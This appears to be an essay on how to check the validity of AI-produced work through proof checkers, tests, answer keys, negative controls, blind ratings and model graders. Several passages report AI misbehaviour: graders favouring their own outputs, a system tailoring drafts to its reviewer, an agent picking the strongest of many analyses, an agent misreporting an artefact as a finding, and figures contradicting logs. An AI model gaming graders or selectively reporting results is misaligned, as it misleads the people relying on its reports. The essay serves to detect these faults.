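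But the order of someone's clicks is still behaviour, so a big enough version of Block's table could store the clicks too and pass this test. Rmus and colleagues found a more practical version of the same problem when they trained other models to imitate the human details on three of the tasks. A classifier then labelled 66% of these models' attempts as human, compared with at most 20% for the three original models. The training had mostly taught the models to match particular measurements, since the figure fell to 39% when the classifier used details that had not been part of the training, and to 20% when the models attempted a different task.

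For most kinds of work, these findings describe the maker rather than the work itself. A CAPTCHA answer, for example, is correct if it selects the right pictures, in any order.

With schoolwork, it matters who did the work as well as how good it is. Richardson and colleagues describe a field experiment in which secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more math practice problems. When the researchers took the tool away, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Their practice answers may have been valid as mathematics, but they were poor evidence of what the students had learned.

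How work was done affects its validity when the standard for that work includes the process. A report of a drug trial is valid only if the trial took place, and a poll is valid only if it reached the people it reports on.

Knowing the process can also help predict how a system will do on work that nobody has checked yet. Suppose two programs each get 1,000 test sums right, one by adding and the other by looking up stored answers. All their answers are valid, but a buyer should prefer the program that adds, because the other will fail on any sum that isn't in its table. A chess coach might likewise worry about a program that predicts pupils' moves only because it has memorised popular openings, which is why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left the first ten half-moves of each game out of their tests.

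### Art

Correctness may not apply to art. An illustration in a medical textbook can put the liver on the wrong side, but it is hard to say what would make an abstract painting incorrect. The philosopher Margaret Boden proposed that an artistic program passes a Turing test if people can't distinguish its work from a person's, if they see as much aesthetic value in it, or both. Meeting the first criterion doesn't guarantee meeting the second, because a program could perfectly imitate bad painters.

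Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tested two formats with 46 Polish students of cognitive science or computer science. When the students saw a human picture beside one by the image generator DALL-E 2, they picked out the machine's 75% of the time. When they saw one picture at a time, they were right 46% of the time. The choice of pictures may explain as much of the gap as the format does, because the two tests used different pictures and the single-picture test had only three, one of which misled 78% of the students. The students did best on a pair that included Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*, with 93% right, presumably because many had seen the painting before.

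The students also rated four other pictures from 1 to 5. The two AI pictures averaged 3.3 and the two human ones 3.2, although preferences differed between the pairs. In one pair the students clearly preferred the AI picture, by 3.9 to 2.7, and in the other they preferred the human one, by 3.4 to 3.0. With two pictures on each side, the averages are very weak evidence about AI art in general. They are also irrelevant to someone choosing a picture for the living room, who can look at the four and pick one.

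Some buyers do care who made a picture. Gajewska cites earlier experiments in which people rated paintings higher when the researchers presented them as human work. For someone who only wants an attractive picture, this preference is probably simple prejudice. But a collector who buys a Klimt is paying partly because Klimt painted it, and would be right to ask for a refund on a flawless copy.

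## Checking validity without asking who made the work

A collector needs to know who painted a work attributed to Klimt, but someone assessing a proof or a program usually only needs to know whether it is right. They can find out with an independent check, though checks vary in how much they depend on the work's appearance. Proof checkers ignore appearance completely, while a language model that grades essays may respond almost entirely to it.

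### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. The proof's style doesn't affect the result, so mathematicians can rely on Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading all of it. Kamitani and Shirakawa list three problems this guarantee doesn't cover: the checker may have a bug, the proof may rest on unproved axioms, and the formal statement may not match what its author intended.

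A mismatched statement is the hardest of these to catch automatically, because the computer can check a proof only against the statement it is given. Suppose a company wants a proof that its sorting program works, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input, duplicates included.

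Something similar can happen in mathematics if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Anyone can prove any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 10, because no such numbers exist. The contradiction is obvious here, but one could easily go unnoticed among a dozen technical assumptions.

People can test a specification by trying it on work they know is wrong. If the empty-list program passes, the specification needs another condition. For a theorem, they can look for at least one object that satisfies all the assumptions. These tests can expose a bad specification, but they can't prove that a specification matches what people wanted.

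### Tests for programs

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct. Developers more often run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the ones they expect. A pass guarantees the right output only for those inputs. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 tests chosen at random would miss the fault about 37% of the time.

Tests also leave out things that people want from code. The AI evaluator METR (2026) studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and the software's own tests check the fixes. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Without knowing which were which, they reviewed 265 AI-written changes that had passed the tests and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

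The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so they were stricter than the projects had been, or at least inconsistent with them. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those faults make a change invalid depends on the specification. A maintainer who has to modify the code next year will care how it is written, though someone who needs a fix tonight may not.

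AI agents may still be able to write acceptable code despite these results. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested dated from late 2025, and later ones may do better. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, because those were already part of the projects.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems. But SWE-bench Verified had already been screened for unfair tests, so other benchmarks may have more of them.

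### Answer keys

If a question has a single right answer, a grader only needs to compare each response with a key. Style does not affect the comparison, but the people who write the keys make mistakes.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers were first marked wrong, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, all the disputed answers turned out to be right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

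Two other problems did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was reasonable, and the final key accepts the alternatives that came up. Because people can write a formula in many equivalent ways, Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for a number, which a simple program can compare with the key.

Other physics benchmarks have had much worse problems. Physicists reviewed six of them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They separated the model's real mistakes from errors in the question or answer key and from correct answers that the grader had rejected. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. On the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 cases they reviewed were real mistakes by the model.

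The table shows how GPT-5.6-Sol's scores changed on the other three, which use original questions by experts.

| Benchmark | Questions before review | Questions after review | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The model's score on HLE-Physics rose only because the review removed questions. It averaged about 96 right answers out of 202 before the review and 91 out of 116 after it. The physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked all of the model's attempts wrong. This saves a lot of work, but removing questions that a model failed can only raise its score. The review would also have missed any question where the key was wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer.

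CMT-Benchmark is better evidence because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The score still rose by 26 points, so the original benchmark had scored the model too low. Anyone correcting an answer key should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only the answers they had marked wrong, so an error shared by the key and the model could have survived in their work too.

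### New data and experiments

A claim about the world can be false even if the text presenting it contains no mistakes in reasoning or calculation. The best check is often to compare the claim with observations that the author could not have seen. Someone has to record the prediction before the comparison, or the author can adjust it to match the results. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend using data from after a model's training ended, secret test questions, and physical experiments with conditions set in advance.

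A successful test proves more when the test data differ more from the training data. Suppose developers test a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays that they kept out of its training. If the same patients appear in the training and test images, the program may be recognising patients rather than pneumonia. The developers can rule this out by keeping every image of some patients out of training and testing only on those patients. But the program might still rely on quirks of the hospital's scanner, and only a test on images from another hospital would reveal this.

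Data also stop being new if developers keep revising a program until it passes. Still, a lower score on a fresh test doesn't necessarily mean they tuned the program to the old one. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a case in which accuracy fell a lot on a new test set that researchers built for a widely used benchmark, mainly because the new items were different.

Repeating a study can mean running its code again on the same data or collecting new data. Running the code again takes little work and can catch errors that a reader would miss. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents typically led one study each. When one laboratory in the experiment set up its own journal, running the studies' code on their data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

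Collecting new data tests the claim itself, but the result can still mislead. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. And two studies with the same fault may agree with each other and both be wrong.

### Negative controls

A negative control like RANDOM-PARRY can show how often a check lets invalid work through. A good control keeps everything that might influence the verdict except validity. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest shuffling the labels on a dataset or disabling part of a model. For a proof, an experimenter could take a correct one, remove a necessary assumption, and rewrite the passage so that it reads as smoothly as the rest. Someone then has to confirm that the altered proof fails. The planted errors should also resemble the machine's own, which the experimenter can learn from proofs that referees have already rejected.

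The control has to go through the whole procedure, including any selection of the best result. Suppose an AI agent tries 20 analyses of a dataset and reports the one with the strongest result. If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. A researcher who shuffles the data and repeats only the reported analysis will get a false positive 5% of the time. But the agent chose that analysis from 20, so the researcher should repeat all 20 on the shuffled data and let the agent choose again. If the analyses are independent, at least one will be significant about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>).

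This makes a big difference to the likelihood ratio. If the agent always finds a real effect, its report has a ratio of 20 according to the first control and only about 1.6 according to the second. In practice, analyses of the same data overlap, so the true rate of false results would probably be between 5% and 64%. Running the whole procedure measures this rate without anyone having to guess the overlap. If a person picks the best result, they also have to pick from the control's results, preferably without knowing that it is a control.

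A few invalid controls aren't enough to show that a check is strict. If none of 20 passes, the true pass rate for invalid items could still be about 14%.

Controls can also be badly made. If invalid images happen to be blurrier than valid ones, judges may reject them for being blurry, and the check will look stricter than it is. Sometimes it is impossible to remove validity without changing appearance. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls in that case and checking whether they give similar results.

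### Blind quality ratings

Treatment plans and legal opinions often have no answer key, and an experiment to test them may be impossible or too slow. Experts can still rate the quality of the work without knowing who made it. Unlike the judges in a discrimination test, they don't have to guess the source.

An early example is the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Victor Yu and colleagues collected ten prescriptions for each of ten patients with meningitis. One came from MYCIN, five came from specialists on Stanford's faculty, three came from two less experienced doctors and a medical student, and one was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists then judged the prescriptions without knowing their sources.

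The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. Each prescriber received 80 verdicts, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two verdicts. This is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but not that it prescribed better. The student's low score also shows that the judges could recognise worse prescriptions.

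A score of 65% would have looked poor without the human prescriptions for comparison. Experts often disagree, as METR's maintainers did with the projects' decisions to accept the human changes. The ratings also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share. To find such a mistake, someone would have to follow the patients and see who recovered.

The eight specialists judged prescriptions without having to decide whether any came from a computer. If they had all recognised MYCIN's style, MYCIN would have failed a discrimination test, but they could still have judged its choice of drugs.

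In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a similar contest for AI-written judicial opinions. A panel of experts would judge work by a program and by average human performers without knowing which was which. Volokh called this a modified John Henry test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program's opinions have to persuade the panel as well as a judge's do, but they don't have to read as if a judge wrote them.

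Persuasion is a risky standard if the panel only reads the opinions, because a program could make its opinion more persuasive by inventing a precedent that settles the case. Someone should therefore look up every case an opinion cites before the panel reads it. The panel can then focus on whether the reasoning is sound, which is much harder to check.

The Remote Labor Index also measures quality, for freelance projects such as architecture and video. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. An agent gets no credit for making the same design as the professional unless the design is good. Claude Fable 5 met the standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's launch.

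### How a label changes the rating

Experimenters hide the source because knowing it can change how people rate the same work. Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde tested this in 2024 with medical advice and more than 2,000 participants. They told some participants that the advice came from a doctor, and others that it came from an AI system or from a doctor using one. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, even though the wording was identical.

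Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found a different pattern in 2023 with advertising and campaign texts. People rated a text higher if they knew that a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI was involved did not change their ratings. Both experiments found an advantage for human work. Because the effect varies with the task and the raters, nobody could use these experiments to calculate a standard correction for ratings by people who know the source, and it is simpler to hide the source.

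Knowing who made the work may influence even experts. In the study of GPT-3's medical answers, only the physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors' answers. The blinded physicians were different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain the difference.

Hiding the name may not be enough if raters can recognise a machine's work from its layout. An experimenter can put everything into the same format, as long as this doesn't change the substance. Having a language model rewrite every item would be risky, because it might correct some errors and introduce others. After the raters have submitted their scores, the experimenter can ask them to guess the sources. If they guess well, the blinding probably failed, and their scores may include some prejudice.

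### Language models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of answers overnight, which no panel of experts could do, but how far we can trust its grades depends on what they are based on. Ansari and colleagues used a model to compare final answers with a key, which is a fairly narrow task. A model that marks an essay out of ten may respond to many of the same features that make invalid work convincing to people.

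Models can also recognise text they have written and tend to prefer it, according to evidence cited by Kamitani and Shirakawa. If a model gives its own report an 8 and a person's better report a 7, a company that relies on the model's grades will choose the worse report. Even the strongest models can fall short of people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

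More advanced models won't necessarily judge work more fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and could be more biased.

The same model is sometimes both a competitor and the judge. In a Carnegie Mellon University test reported by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra checked all 135 papers and found violations of scientific integrity in about 114. It found no violations in 11 of its own 15 papers, compared with 6 for the next best system.

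GPT-6 Astra's lead doesn't prove that the judge was biased, since it is a strong model and may have earned that lead. Many of the violations were also easy to define, such as a number that contradicted the system's own log. But scientists agreed with the judge about scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so its opinions on quality are much less reliable. It would have been better to use a judge from another company, or at least to have people recheck a sample of each system's papers.

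Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend choosing a grader from a different model family, giving it reference answers or other outside information, and never training the graded system on the grader's verdicts. Otherwise, the system can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Kong and colleagues describe a research system that raised its draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. The system also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the draft itself may have improved. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the rise came from better research and how much from tailoring the draft to the reviewer.

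### Choosing checks for a data analysis

Suppose a city runs a reading scheme in 20 of its 40 primary schools and asks an AI agent whether the scheme improved test scores. The agent tries several analyses and writes a clear report concluding that the scheme raised scores by four points. The city has to decide whether to pay for the scheme in the other 20 schools.

The city doesn't need to know whether the report could pass for a statistician's. A formal proof wouldn't help much either, because it could show that the code calculates an average correctly but not that the average answers the city's question.

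The easiest useful check is to rerun the agent's code on the original spreadsheet and compare every number in the report with the output. This would catch invented and miscopied figures, like the ones that did not match the logs in the Carnegie Mellon test.

But rerunning the code also reproduces its mistakes. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as a key finding about the models. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would presumably give much the same result. The reading scheme's spreadsheet might likewise record absent pupils as scoring zero, so somebody should check the missing values and a few raw records before trusting any average.

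Next, the city can test how easily the agent reports an improvement that isn't there. It makes 100 copies of the spreadsheet and, in each one, randomly changes which 20 schools are listed as having the scheme. It shuffles whole schools rather than individual pupils because pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores. The agent then does the entire job on each copy, including choosing the analysis, and the file names don't reveal that the data are shuffled.

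Suppose the agent reports an improvement in 30 of the 100 copies. The city then adds four points to the scores in the supposed scheme schools and runs the agent again. This time it reports an improvement in 90. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3. An official who had thought the scheme was as likely to work as not should now be 75% confident that it works.

The city could do better by choosing one sensible analysis in advance and not letting the agent try others. If the agent then reported an improvement in 5 of the shuffled copies and 85 of those with the added points, the ratio would be 17. The same official could be about 94% confident if this analysis also found an improvement in the real data. Chandra and colleagues paid about $2.33 per physics problem for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, each set of 200 runs would cost about $470, which is very little compared with the cost of a reading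 scheme in 20 schools.

None of these checks would reveal that the schools in the scheme differed from the others from the start. If head teachers volunteered for the scheme, the keenest schools may have joined, and their scores might have risen without it. Shuffling can't detect this because it breaks the link between the scheme and everything else about the schools. A statistician who asked how the city chose the schools would spot the problem, and could compare each school's scores with its results from earlier years.

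If doubts remain, the city can introduce the scheme in 10 of the other 20 schools, chosen by lottery, and compare them with the 10 that have to wait. Keen schools would then be equally likely to end up in either group. With so few schools, the comparison could easily miss a gain of four points, so the city might want to persuade a neighbouring city to join.
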